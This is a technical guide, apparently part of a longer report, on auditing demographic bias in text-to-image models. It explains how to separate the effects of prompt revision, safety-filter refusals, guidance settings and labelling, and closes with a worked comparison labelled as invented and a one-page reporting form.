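| Qwen-Image | Language model | 0.867 | 0.897 | 0.728 |

With InternVL3, both language-model systems score above all four others. With GPT-4o, FLUX.1 Kontext scores above SANA 1.5. With the different age groups, SANA 1.5 ranks in the middle. The two families also differ in size, training images and other ways, so even a consistent gap wouldn't show that the language model caused it.

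Removing the default system prompt is a better test, because the weights stay the same. It lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. SANA 1.5's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The default instructions therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap between the families.

Park and colleagues give the system prompt more weight than this, partly because removing it weakened the link between occupations and gender in the models' numerical representations of the prompt. Another reason is that when they decoded these representations into text, the text agreed with the pictures on demographic attributes 64% of the time. That isn't a high rate for gender, because unrelated text and pictures would agree 62.5% of the time if each showed men in three quarters of cases.

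The wording of the instruction seems to matter more than whether there is one. When the researchers had each model's own language model write a new instruction for every prompt to anticipate stereotypes, the average score fell to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA 1.5. A fixed instruction to be fair slightly worsened the scores for plain occupations.

Most of these models don't write out a new prompt. The image generator uses the language model's internal representations directly, so the auditor has no revised text to save. This explains how Urman and colleagues described Flux-2-Dev as having no revision layer while Park and colleagues list a default system prompt for FLUX.2. The causal test is still valid because any built-in instruction would apply to both the original and revised prompts. But FLUX.2 supports prompt upsampling, which expands the prompt before generation, so an auditor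 should check that it is off.

Park and colleagues' long prompts show how rewriting a prompt can affect bias in an open model. A small language model expanded each occupation into a paragraph, often adding a gender or an age. For example, "a credit analyst" became a young woman in her late twenties. With InternVL3 as judge, the bias score in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 0.756 for plain occupations to 0.841 for the expanded prompts, and it also rose in the other five models. Part of this increase may come from the study's design, because each expanded prompt produced ten images, so one added "woman" could give ten women. A service that revises every request separately might vary the gender between requests.

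### Splitting a gap into revision and remainder

If a service returns its revised prompts, the auditor can estimate how much of a gap comes from revision by rerunning those prompts in an open model, as Urman and colleagues did. Let P_S(R) be the share of women from the service, which draws from revised prompts. Let P_M(x) be the open model's share with the original prompt and P_M(R) its share with the service's revised prompts. Then:

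P_S(R) − P_M(x) = [P_M(R) − P_M(x)] + [P_S(R) − P_M(R)]

The first bracket is the revision part, and the second is everything else.

The auditor sends the lawyer prompt to the service in, for example, 500 separate requests and saves each revised prompt with its picture. The open model then makes one picture from each of the 500 revised prompts, using seeds 0 to 499, and another 500 from the original prompt with the same seeds. Using each revised prompt only once preserves the variety of revisions that the service's users get.

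Before the rerun, the auditor should label what each revised prompt specifies about the lawyer. Searching for "woman", "she", "Black" or "elderly" is a good start, but someone has to check whom the words describe. In one of Park and colleagues' expanded prompts, "elderly" describes a home health aide's patient. If the revised prompts aren't in English, the auditor needs word lists in those languages or a translation. GPT Image returned 52.6% of Urman and colleagues' revised prompts in another language.

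In this invented example, the open model generates 125 women (25%) from the original prompt. The table shows the results for the revised prompts.

| Revised prompt specifies | Requests | Women, service | Women, open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 240 | 238 | 235 |
| A man | 140 | 2 | 3 |
| No gender | 120 | 60 | 22 |
| All | 500 | 300 (60%) | 260 (52%) |

Prompt revision accounts for 27 of the 35 percentage points in the gap, leaving a remainder of eight. If all the pictures are treated as independent, each part has a 95% margin of error of about six points. The paired formula for shared seeds would probably narrow the margin on the revision part. It also applies to the remainder, because the service and the open model generated pictures from the same 500 texts.

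Prompt revision hid most of the difference between the two image models, which appeared to be only eight points. The revised prompt had already determined the lawyer's gender in 380 of the 500 requests. In the other 120, the service drew women half the time and the open model 18% of the time. An auditor who wants to compare the models' weights should report those 120 requests separately.

The service's guidance, sampler and safety filter may also differ, so even that row doesn't compare weights alone. The prompts that don't state a gender may still contain other clues to it, such as a tie or a sundress. The rerun captures the effect of these clues, which a count of gender words misses.

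### When the split fails

The split assumes that the open model responds to the revised text much as the service's image model does. If the open model's images don't reflect some of the added words, the revision part is too small. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's images failed to reflect words for gender, race and age more often than DALL·E 2's did. The first two rows of the table are a check on the assumption. If the open model had drawn a woman for only 180 of the 240 prompts that specified one, it would be a poor stand-in.

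The open model can also miss added words because the revised prompt is too long. SDXL's text encoders accept at most 77 tokens, or somewhat under 60 words, and the usual software drops the rest. DALL·E 3's revision of "A Doctor" exceeded that limit, but the words about gender came early enough to be kept. The limit may also partly explain why revision had less effect on SDXL Lightning than on Flux-2-Dev in Urman and colleagues' test.

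Two models can also react differently to words that both follow. Wan and colleagues added the same phrase, asking for people irrespective of gender, to prompts for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They measured how many more genders appeared than the historical record supported, as a percentage of the genders possible. The figure rose by 15.9 points for DALL·E 3 and only 4.3 for Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 3 may have revised the phrase, so the difference may not come only from how the models react to it. It is still a good reason to run the split with at least two open models and report both results.

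If the caller can turn revision off, as Google documents for Imagen 4, the auditor can measure its effect without a stand-in. Suppose that with revision off, 35% of the people in the example service's images are women. Revision then adds 25 points in the service, close to the 27 points measured on the open model, and the two systems differ by ten points on the original prompt.

The returned text may also not be the whole input, because a provider could add instructions after the revision that an auditor could not see. A refused request usually leaves no revised prompt to rerun, so the split describes only the pictures that the service delivered.

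For services that don't return revised prompts, an auditor can only look for signs of revision. One test is to compare a short prompt for a lawyer with a long one that also describes the desk, lighting and clothes without implying a gender. The long prompt leaves a reviser less to add. If the share of women falls from 60% with the short prompt to 35% with the long one, but stays near 25% for both in several open models, revision is a likely cause, though the longer text might simply affect the service's model differently. Another test is to leave the prompt unfinished, as in "a lawyer holding a sign that says". If the service adds words to the end of the prompt, some of them may appear on the sign. A blank or sensible sign doesn't rule out revision, because a reviser that rewrites the whole sentence would leave no such trace.

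## Counting what safety filters remove

An auditor can label only the pictures that a service delivers. If 60 of 1,000 requests for a picture of a lawyer return nothing, nobody outside the company can say who would have appeared in those 60. The share of women among the other 940 may therefore be lower or higher than it would have been across all 1,000, whether or not the service revised the prompts.

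### Refused, withheld, softened or banned

A safety filter can refuse a prompt or withhold a finished picture, and an auditor should count the two separately when the error message shows which occurred. A filter that reads only the prompt "a photo of a lawyer" can't remove more women than men, because the prompt doesn't mention gender. A filter can remove more women than men if a prompt reviser has added a gender before the filter reads the prompt, or if the filter checks the finished picture.

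Silent replacement and softening are harder to notice because the system still returns a picture. In Diffusers, the safety checker for early versions of Stable Diffusion replaces a flagged picture with a black one. A face detector would reject the black picture, and a careless auditor would record a detection failure instead of a filtered image. A service can also soften the request. When Urman and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 for an opposition politician in Australia, the revised prompt described "a generic politician in Australia, with neutral features". OpenAI may have intended this as a precaution, or the reviser may have accidentally dropped the word "opposition", but the log shows a successful request in either case.

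Some services refuse to depict people at all, as Gemini did after February 2024, so there are no group shares to measure. Partial bans are more common. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) studied how image models depict girls of different races, but had to leave out Google's Imagen models because they refused most requests for pictures of minors. If a service draws only adults, an auditor who measures age should compare its pictures with the adult population, because a reference share that includes children would make the service look skewed simply because of its adults-only rule.

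### What the missing pictures could have shown

Removed pictures are missing data. They distort the group share only if the filter removes one group at a higher rate than another. Let p be the share of women before filtering, and let f_w and f_m be the fractions of women's and men's pictures that the filter removes. The auditor then observes:

p(1 − f_w) / [p(1 − f_w) + (1 − p)(1 − f_m)]

Suppose half of a model's pictures of lawyers show women and half show men, and the filter removes 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men. Out of 1,000 pictures, 450 of women and 490 of men remain, so the observed share of women is 450/940, or 47.9%. If the filter removed 10% of both, the share would stay at 50%.

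An auditor rarely knows f_w and f_m, but can still work out how far the missing pictures could move the result. Suppose 1,000 requests to another service yield 940 images, of which 400 (42.6%) show women. The share of women before filtering was 40% (400/1,000) if all 60 missing pictures would have shown men, and 46% (460/1,000) if all would have shown women. The share before filtering must lie between these bounds, provided that each missing picture would have shown one man or one woman. Allowing for chance, by taking the lower Wilson limit for 40% and the upper one for 46%, widens the range to 37.0%–49.1%.

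The bounds are always as far apart as the fraction of requests that returned nothing, here six percentage points. An auditor can use them to see when a filter can't explain a difference between two systems. If an open model with no filter draws women in 50% of its pictures, the service's share is at least four points lower, whatever the filter removed. If the open model's share is 45%, the auditor can't tell which system would draw more women without filtering.

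An auditor can narrow the bounds by making an assumption about the filter. If the filter removes images of neither gender at more than three times the rate of the other, the share before filtering lies between 41.1% and 44.2%. The auditor needs some evidence for the factor of three, and the report should also give the wider bounds.

Missing pictures could change the ranking of models in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent four models 1,831 prompts that each described a scene but left out an attribute such as race or gender, and requested three images per prompt. A vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it reflected a stereotype. The last column of the table gives the average if every missing picture scored 0 and if every one scored 5.

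| Model | Requests that returned an image | Average stereotype score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 78.8% | 3.16 | 2.49 to 3.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 100% | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 3.47 to 3.49 |

Gemini has the lowest score, but its range covers the scores of all three other models. It would tie with Stable Diffusion if its missing pictures averaged about 3.42, which is below the average for GPT Image 2's pictures. Dai and colleagues point out that Gemini's score is based on a different set of prompts, because it returned nothing for 44.0% of the prompts about race, 29.9% about religion and 19.0% about professions.

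A fairer comparison would use only the prompts for which every model returned a picture. The results would apply only to prompts that the strictest service accepts, which may be the least sensitive ones.

A safety filter may not have caused all of Gemini's gaps. The prompts that failed on all three tries included "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" and one about a bartender "being described" after taking an order. None contained slurs, sex or violence. In Gemini's chat interface, the researchers got text instead of a picture for some prompts about race and religion. They count these as refusals, but some of the prompts read like requests for a written description, and Gemini, which can also write, may have answered them that way. An auditor should save any text the model returns and have someone check whether it is a refusal or an answer. Starting every prompt with "a photo of"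 would probably prevent some of the confusion.

### Refusals concentrated in a few topics

The overall refusal rate for everyday prompts is often low. Urman and colleagues sent 8,960 prompts to each service. DALL·E 3 never produced an image for 152 of them (1.7%), and GPT Image 1.5 never did for 105 (1.2%). Imagen 4 produced an image for every prompt. If an audit of lawyers or nurses had refusal rates like these, filtering could change the overall share of women by at most about two percentage points.

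Average refusal rates can hide much higher rates for particular topics. Almost all of DALL·E 3's refusals were for prompts about politics. The next table gives the highest refusal rates for those prompts, along with the rate for the English-speaking places.

| Place named in the prompt | Language of the prompt | Politics requests refused by DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Simplified Chinese | 72% |
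| Taiwan | Traditional Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine | Ukrainian | 52% |
| Russia | Russian | 50% |
| English-speaking places | English | Under 17% |

These rates seem to count images rather than prompts. Each place had 20 politics prompts, so a percentage of prompts would have to be a multiple of five. The researchers requested five images per prompt from DALL·E 3, or 100 politics images per place, so a rate of 72% could mean 72 refused images.

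The researchers interpret the pattern as a geographic skew in moderation, with more refusals for non-Western and often undemocratic places. But the language of the prompts changed with the place, so the filter may have reacted to Chinese or Ukrainian text rather than to the country. Sending the same prompts about China in English would help separate the two effects. GPT Image 1.5 most often refused prompts about policing and crime, immigration, and politics, but it refused no more than 20% in any of these categories, and the researchers saw no major skew between places.

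Imagen refused none of these prompts, but Castleman and Korolova met refusals when they requested pictures of minors. A low refusal rate on one set of prompts therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another, so auditors should report the rate for each prompt, or at least for each topic.

### Why retries hide the problem

Many audit scripts resend failed requests, which can hide nearly all refusals from the results. If a service refuses 30% of requests at random and the script tries each one up to five times, only about 0.2% (0.3⁵) will end without an image.

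The number of attempts also affects comparisons between services. Urman and colleagues made up to five attempts per image, and they wanted five images per prompt from DALL·E 3 but one from each of the other two services. A prompt therefore counted as blocked only after 25 refusals on DALL·E 3, but after five on GPT Image 1.5. If each request had an 80% chance of refusal, five attempts would all fail 33% of the time and 25 attempts 0.4% of the time. So the counts of 152 and 105 probably understate how much stricter DALL·E 3 was.

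Refusals can vary from one attempt to the next. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) asked two services to edit 1,002 computer-generated faces so that each person appeared to have a given race and sexual orientation, trying each request up to five times. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the same request, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was consistent and refused almost nothing.

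After five tries, OpenAI's model had still refused 24% of the requests. The first-try refusal rate could also have been 24%, if the model refused the same requests every time. If all requests had the same chance of refusal and the tries were independent, the first-try rate would have been about 75%. An auditor can't calculate the first-try rate from the final count alone, so they have to log each attempt.

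Retrying also doesn't remove the bias that a filter causes. In the earlier example, the model draws women half the time, and the filter removes 10% of the women and 2% of the men. If the script keeps trying until it has 1,000 pictures, it will need about 1,064 attempts, and women will still make up 47.9% of the result. Each new picture has to pass the same filter, so the replacements have the same skew as the pictures that passed the first time. But the data set now looks complete, so an auditor won't calculate any bounds.

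It is better to fix the number of requests in advance and resend only those that failed for technical reasons, such as a timeout. The one real advantage of retrying refused requests is that it stops a frequently refused prompt from counting for less in an overall average. Calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging the shares also prevents this, without retries, unless a prompt returns no pictures at all.

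### Evidence of unequal filtering

Few audits of image generators have looked at safety filters. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) list 20 studies in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, and only one of them examined a safety checker.

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate one picture for each of 4,614 captions written for real photographs. The safety checker flagged 36 of the pictures. Captions of photographs that showed only women made up 35% of the set but 52% of the flagged cases.

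The published percentages are consistent with 16 flagged captions for women and 11 for men, or 1.0% of the women's captions and 0.6% of the men's. With so few flagged captions, the difference could easily be due to chance. Garcia and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the checker was stricter with pictures of women or the model produced more explicit pictures from women's captions. Even if the rates are right, filtering at these rates would lower women's share of the images only from 50% to about 49.9%.

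The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for text. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (Balestri, 2024) reports that ChatGPT-4o answered 56% of written requests about sex or violence that mentioned a man, but only 7% of similar requests that mentioned a woman. The study used only four requests of each kind, repeated 30 times each, so the exact figures depend heavily on the wording. The same researcher, listed as Balestrio, later wrote the comparison of Gemini and GPT Image 1.5.

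The image part of the study doesn't show the same gap, and it provides no evidence that OpenAI's image filter removed more women than men. Balestri used a single scene and allowed up to ten attempts per change. The service refused nudity for both men and women, and the requests for violence didn't specify a gender.

Other studies have found differences by race and sexual orientation. In the face-editing experiment, OpenAI's model refused requests mentioning "gay" more often than those mentioning "straight", and requests for Asian or Hispanic faces more often than those for Black or white ones. Castleman and Korolova sent Meta's image generator requests for sexualised pictures of girls and young women, many of which a service ought to refuse. It refused somewhat less often when the prompt specified a Black girl than a white or Asian one. The differences weren't statistically significant, but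 the researchers made as few as 15 requests per prompt, so even ten refusals for one group and five for another could be due to chance.

All of these requests named a group or asked for sensitive content, so they don't show what a filter does with a prompt like "a photo of a lawyer", where the picture itself would have to trigger it. Filters could plausibly remove ordinary pictures of some groups more often than others, but there is little evidence that they do.

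An auditor can test a service by sending equal numbers of requests for "a woman lawyer" and "a man lawyer" and comparing how many pictures come back. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 10% and 2%, the auditor needs roughly 140 requests per group. For rates of 2% and 1%, the auditor needs about 2,300. The measured rates can also correct the counts from a prompt that names no gender. If the filter removes 10% of pictures of women and 2% of pictures of men, then 450 delivered pictures of women and 490 of men correspond to 500 of each before filtering (450/0.90 and 490/0.98). This correction assumes that the filter reacts to a picture the same way whether or not the prompt names a gender.

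How an auditor scores refusals also affects the measured bias. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested three language models on prompts about Americans and North Koreans. In the first data set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. Dropping the refusals removed this difference from the results, while keeping them made North Koreans look better treated, because most of the scoring tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones treated a polite refusal as unbiased. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the bias in completed answers, which works equally well for pictures.

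Automatic counts can also miss refusals. In a second data set, their search for "I can't" initially missed 20 refusals because Llama had used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. This alone cut the measured ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15. For image services, counting error codes is safer than searching the reply text, but an auditor still needs to read a sample of the replies that contain no picture.

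### Switching a checker off, keeping it or sharing one

With some open models, the auditor can choose whether to use a safety checker, and the choice depends on what the audit is for. An audit of an app should use the same filter as the app's users and report the refusal rate alongside the share of women.

An audit of the weights should include every picture the model generates, if its licence allows this. The auditor can save and label all the pictures, and use the checker only to record which ones it would have removed. This gives f_w and f_m directly, and lets the auditor calculate both the filtered and the unfiltered share from the same pictures. Labellers should know in advance that some pictures may be explicit or violent.

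When an auditor compares an open model with a closed service, switching off the open model's safety checker leaves the service's filter in place. Keeping the checker on doesn't make the two systems equal either, because their filters may remove different things. The auditor could also apply one common filter to the pictures from every system. Suppose an open model produces 250 women in 1,000 pictures of lawyers, and the common filter removes 15 women and five men. The share of women falls from 25.0% to 24.0%, and the auditor would compare the 24.0% with the share of women in the service's pictures after the same filter.

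A common filter works only if it removes everything that the service's own filter would. Otherwise, the open model's sample still contains kinds of pictures that the service has withheld. The auditor can't fully check this because the withheld pictures aren't available, so the service's result still needs bounds.

The common filter may also be biased. Two possible choices are LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, classifiers that judge whether a picture is safe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares their scores with safety ratings from people of different demographic groups, for explicit, violent and biased pictures. If these groups disagree about which pictures are unsafe, any single filter will match some people's judgement better than others'. An auditor could run both classifiers and check whether the choice changes the result. For ordinary prompts about occupations, a common filter will probably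 remove too few pictures to matter much, and the unfiltered share, with bounds for the service, is simpler to explain.

### Pictures the auditor removes

Auditors discard pictures too, often more than the service does. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, dropped more than a quarter of theirs. Face classifiers, a common way to assign gender, need a visible face, so they can't label a surgeon in a mask or a firefighter seen from behind. If men's faces are hidden more often than women's, dropping these pictures raises the measured share of women. Methods that use the whole picture can label them, but may do so based on clothes or surroundings.

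Balestrio had no such losses, because the detector found a face in all 3,200 pictures. The prompts asked for photorealistic people with no job or activity, which probably helped. In pictures with several faces, Balestrio analysed only the largest. This rule also needs reporting, because it undercounts women if a model tends to put men in front. The total of exactly 400 pictures per prompt and service doesn't show whether the services refused any requests, since a script that retried until it had 400 would give the same total.

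The auditor's exclusions are easier to deal with than a provider's because the pictures still exist. Suppose that in the example with 940 delivered images, the face detector rejects 40 and the classifier labels the rest as 380 women and 520 men. The measured share of women is 42.2%. If the 60 missing and 40 rejected pictures are all treated as unknown, the share before filtering could be from 38% to 48%. If someone then looks at the 40 rejected pictures and finds 20 women and 20 men, the count returns to 400 women in 940 pictures and the bounds return to 40% and 46%.

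A request for a lawyer may return an empty office or a set of scales. The auditor should take rejected pictures like these out of the total, because they show no person whose gender could be counted. The auditor should also report how many there were, because a system that often draws them leaves fewer people to count. If a picture shows a person but nobody can tell their gender, it stays in the total as unknown, and the bounds should allow for it.

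## Running and reporting a comparison: a worked example

In this invented example, a newspaper wants to know whether a closed image service shows more women than an open model when people ask for "a photo of a lawyer". An auditor sends the prompt to the service 420 times. The service blocks 20 requests and returns 400 pictures, of which 100 show women (25%). The open model, at its default guidance scale of 4, shows women in 72 of 400 pictures (18%).

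The auditor first states the question, then fixes versions and dates and runs a pilot. Next, the auditor runs both systems at their defaults, sweeps the open model's guidance scale, repeats a control prompt and then analyses the results. The auditor saves revised prompts and refusals throughout.

### Before the run

The newspaper might print that the service shows more women than the open model at default settings, or that the service's trained model is less biased. Before making any pictures, the auditor writes down both claims and a rule for each. The first claim requires a 95% interval for the gap, the service's share of women minus the open model's, that lies entirely above zero. The second requires at least that the service's share be higher than the open model's at every guidance scale tested on the open model, and even that wouldn't be enough if the service might be revising prompts.

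Calling a model "less biased" also requires a reference share of women. The auditor picks one half, so a higher share of women counts as less bias here. With a reference of 20%, the open model would look less biased. Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defend such choices, and ask them to explain their targets.

They also distinguish target fairness, where researchers name an ideal and measure the distance to it, from threshold fairness, where they also set a pass mark. In their view, anyone who claims to have achieved fairness must have registered a pass mark in advance. The newspaper doesn't need one because it only wants to compare two systems, but a regulator deciding whether to approve either system would.

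Next, the auditor records the service's dated model name, the exact revision of the open model's files, the access route for each and the planned dates. The auditor then runs a pilot of 20 pictures per system to check whether the script logs errors properly and whether "lawyer" sometimes produces an empty courtroom. The pilot pictures don't enter the final count, because the auditor may change the procedure after seeing them.

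The auditor also has to decide how many pictures to make. If the true shares are 25% and 18%, 400 pictures from each system give about a two in three chance of detecting the gap. An 80% chance would take about 540 from each. The auditor settles for 400.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a similar sequence in *Evaluation Cards*, a reporting system for AI tests of all kinds. They reviewed 52 papers and derived a framework that puts preregistration, the scoring rule and the pilot before the run, and the logging of settings during it.

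### During the run

The auditor sends the service 42 requests a day for ten days, one picture per request, and logs blocked requests without retrying them. The service blocks 20 requests, and the error messages show that it had already made the picture each time. The service returns no revised prompts to save.

The auditor runs the open model on their own machine with seeds 0 to 399. After the default run, they repeat the same seeds at guidance scales of 1, 2 and 5, keeping everything else fixed.

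Auditors should log the labelling step too. *ContextBias* (2026), a study of how bias changes with the setting described in the prompt, used a closed model, GPT-5-mini, to label attributes in pictures. For each picture, the researchers stored the version of the labelling prompt, the version of the list of permitted labels and a hash of the vision tool's response. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. It can show that a later run gave a different response, but it can't be used to recover the original. Auditors should therefore save the full response as well, especially when the labelling model is a closed service that could change.

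To check whether the service changed during the audit, the auditor sends a control prompt, "a photo of a person", 200 times before the main run and 200 times after it. Women appear in 96 pictures the first time (48%) and 103 the second (51.5%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small, but with samples of this size a real shift of five points could also easily be missed. The auditor could send another 200 control requests before publication, perhaps months later, to see whether the finding is likely to be out of date.

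### The gap at default settings

The gap at default settings is seven percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.7. The separate intervals for the two shares, 21.0% to 29.5% for the service and 14.5% to 22.1% for the open model, overlap slightly. This doesn't contradict the result, because the claim is about the difference between the shares, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

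Labelling errors could create the whole gap. If both systems really drew women 18% of the time and the classifier mistook 28 men in the service's pictures for women, then 28 of the service's 100 pictures labelled as women would show men. Alternatively, if the classifier missed 28 women in the open model's pictures, a random 100 of the 328 pictures labelled as men would contain about nine women. The auditor therefore checks all 172 pictures labelled as women and, from each system, a random 100 labelled as men, and in this example finds no errors.

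The blocked pictures affect any claim about what the service's model drew before filtering, but not the first claim, which is about what people receive. Depending on whom the 20 blocked pictures would have shown, the share of women before filtering was between 23.8% (100 in 420) and 28.6% (120 in 420). Even the lower figure is above the open model's 18%, although the interval for that gap, 0.3 to 11.4 points, only just excludes zero.

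### The guidance sweep

| Guidance scale (w) of the open model | Women, open model | Service minus open model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 of 400 (36%) | −11 points | −17.3 to −4.7 |
| 2 | 124 of 400 (31%) | −6 points | −12.2 to 0.2 |
| 4 (default) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 7 points | 1.3 to 12.7 |
| 5 | 64 of 400 (16%) | 9 points | 3.4 to 14.6 |

The ranking reverses at guidance scales of 2 and below. The reversal could be due to chance at 2, but it is clear at 1. The blocked pictures can't restore the service's lead at either scale, because 28.6% is still below both 31% and 36%.

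The open model's share varies by 20 points across the sweep, almost three times the gap between the two systems at default settings, and matches the service's 25% near a guidance scale of 3. If the open model's developer had set the default to 2, the newspaper would have found the opposite ranking with the same weights.

The data therefore support the first claim for this prompt, but not the second. They also don't show that the open model's weights are less biased, because nobody outside the company knows the service's guidance scale, or whether it has one. The newspaper shouldn't say that the company trained a fairer model, but it could print: "When we asked for a photo of a lawyer in November 2026, the service showed women in 25% of its pictures and the open model, at its default settings, in 18%."

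### Testing many prompts

If the auditor had tested 20 occupations and the newspaper had reported only the result for lawyers, the 95% interval would be misleading, because about one in 20 such intervals excludes zero by chance when there is no gap.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each interval needs 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. The interval for lawyers then runs from −1.7 to 15.7 points, which includes zero, so the lawyer result no longer counts as a finding. If the shares stayed the same, the auditor would need about 625 pictures from each system for it to count.

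This correction is strict because it is designed to avoid even one false finding. An auditor who can accept a small proportion of false findings could use the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two systems had the same share. The p-value for lawyers is about 0.016. With 20 occupations and a 5% limit on the expected proportion of false findings, the lawyer result would count as a finding if at least six other occupations had p-values of 0.016 or lower.

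A third option is to ask only about the average gap over all 20 occupations. This is a single test, so it needs no correction. Twenty pictures per occupation would measure the average about as precisely as 400 pictures measured the lawyer gap, but would give very little information about any one occupation.

### Saving money

The pilot, main run and control prompts come to 840 requests, which cost about $34 at four cents a picture. The open model makes about 1,600 pictures, which would take a little over two hours at the five seconds per picture that Rahman and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A larger model would take longer.

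Human labelling can cost more than generating the pictures. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, paid two cents per answer and collected at least five answers per picture. At five answers per picture, labelling all 2,000 pictures in the example would cost $200, and the hand check of 372 pictures about $37. The two-cent rate was based on a wage of $16 an hour, which allows only four and a half seconds per answer.

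An auditor on a small budget should first cut extra occupations. The verdict will then cover fewer prompts, but each result will still be usable. The auditor can next drop guidance scales 2 and 5 from the sweep. This halves the open model's running time, and the runs at 1 and 4 still show that the ranking depends on guidance.

Halving the number of pictures at default settings would be a mistake. With 200 from each system and the same shares, the interval would run from −1 to 15 points, which includes zero, so the auditor would have no finding to publish. Keeping the log takes almost no effort, so there is no reason to cut it.

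### A one-page form

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues for short summaries of AI evaluations because reports often lack the information needed to repeat a test or hold anyone responsible for it. The form below applies this idea to image generators, using the invented comparison as an example.

| Entry | Closed service | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and rule, set in advance | More women at defaults, if the 95% interval for the gap is above zero | Same |
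| Prompt and how chosen | "a photo of a lawyer"; chosen before the pilot | Same |
| Model version | Provider's dated name | Exact file revision; not distilled |
| Access route | Provider's programming interface | Own machine; software versions in log |
| Dates | 2–11 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Seed | Not disclosed | 0 to 399, reused at every scale |
| Guidance scale | Not disclosed | 4 (default), also 1, 2 and 5; 1 means none added |
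| Sampler and steps | Not disclosed | Euler, no added noise, 28 steps; not varied |
| Resolution and precision | 1024 × 1024; precision not disclosed | 1024 × 1024; 16-bit |
| Prompt revision | Not disclosed | None |
| Safety filter | Default level; rules not disclosed | None |
| Requests, blocks, pictures | 420, 20, 400; no retries | 400, 0, 400 at each scale |
| Labelling | Classifier; hand check found no errors; none unlabelled | Same |
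| Women at defaults (95% interval) | 25% (21.0% to 29.5%) | 18% (14.5% to 22.1%) |
| Bounds for blocked pictures | 23.8% to 28.6% | Not applicable |
| Setting range | Not measured | 16% to 36% across guidance scales |
| Control prompt | 48% before, 51.5% after | Not applicable |
| Available to others | Pictures and log | Pictures, log, seeds and code |

The form uses three phrases for missing information. "Not disclosed" means the provider keeps the setting hidden, or doesn't say whether it exists. "Not applicable" means the entry makes no sense for that system. "Not measured" means the auditor could have looked but didn't. A blank could mean any of these, so the auditor should never leave one.

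Many entries in the service's column are "not disclosed". This isn't the auditor's fault, but it limits what the auditor can conclude, because any of the undisclosed settings might explain the gap.

### What existing proposals and benchmarks record

For each paper in their survey, Smith and colleagues extracted the model type, data set, prompts, demographic attributes, measures, findings and methods for reducing bias. Seeds, samplers, guidance scales and safety filters aren't on that list, so the survey doesn't show how many audits reported them. But the researchers want fairness claims to allow for imperfect labels and for variation between prompts and seeds. To check whether a claim does so, a reader needs the prompts, the number of seeds and the labelling error rate.

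In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose THUMB cards, which are templates for auditing gender bias. The cards' requirements depend on the risk level of the pictures' intended use under the European Union's AI Act. Each card describes the context, a scenario in which bias might appear, an example of harm, the harms to test for and the audit strategy.

For police sketches, their high-risk example, they ask for the generation parameters, the labelling method's known failures and checks across seeds and prompt wordings. For public health or media pictures, they ask for the prompts, the settings and a summary of the labelling method's limits. For classroom pictures, they ask mainly for the prompts and settings.

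The cards cover who might be harmed and how, which the one-page form leaves out, but their term "generation parameters" is vague. An auditor could list an open model's resolution and step count but forget the guidance scale, or not realise that a closed service's prompt revision belongs on the list. Attaching the form to a THUMB card could fill that gap. Luna and colleagues say they haven't yet tested the cards as a complete audit procedure.

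The evidence that Rahman and colleagues want from a provider, described earlier, matches the open model's column more closely than the closed model's. It doesn't include prompt revision or safety filters, which matter much more for a commercial service than for the copy of Stable Diffusion they tested.

For the HEIM benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested 26 models on 12 qualities, including bias, and ran each model with the default settings from its interface or code repository. They describe this as evaluating the models under the same conditions. The prompts and measures were the same, but each model ran with the settings its developer had chosen.

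For gender bias, they made eight pictures per prompt, used CLIP to label each one "a photo of a male" or "a photo of a female", and measured how far the share of women was from one half. Eight pictures are too few for this measure. A model that generated men and women equally often would produce four of each only 27% of the time, and its average distance from one half would be about 0.14 instead of zero. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove this error, which makes balanced models look more biased than they are.

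HEIM records how often DALL·E 2's interface rejected a request and how often Stable Diffusion's checker blacked out a picture, but it counts both under toxicity. Someone who reads only the gender scores wouldn't learn how many pictures were missing. CLIP is also given only two gender options, so it would assign a gender even to a black square unless the researchers had removed it first.

HEIM's results give some useful evidence about settings. For gender bias, the benchmark reports each model's win rate, which is the probability that it shows less bias than another model picked at random.

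| System | Win rate, gender bias |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt reviser (Promptist) | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.58 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, weak | 0.44 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, medium | 0.46 |
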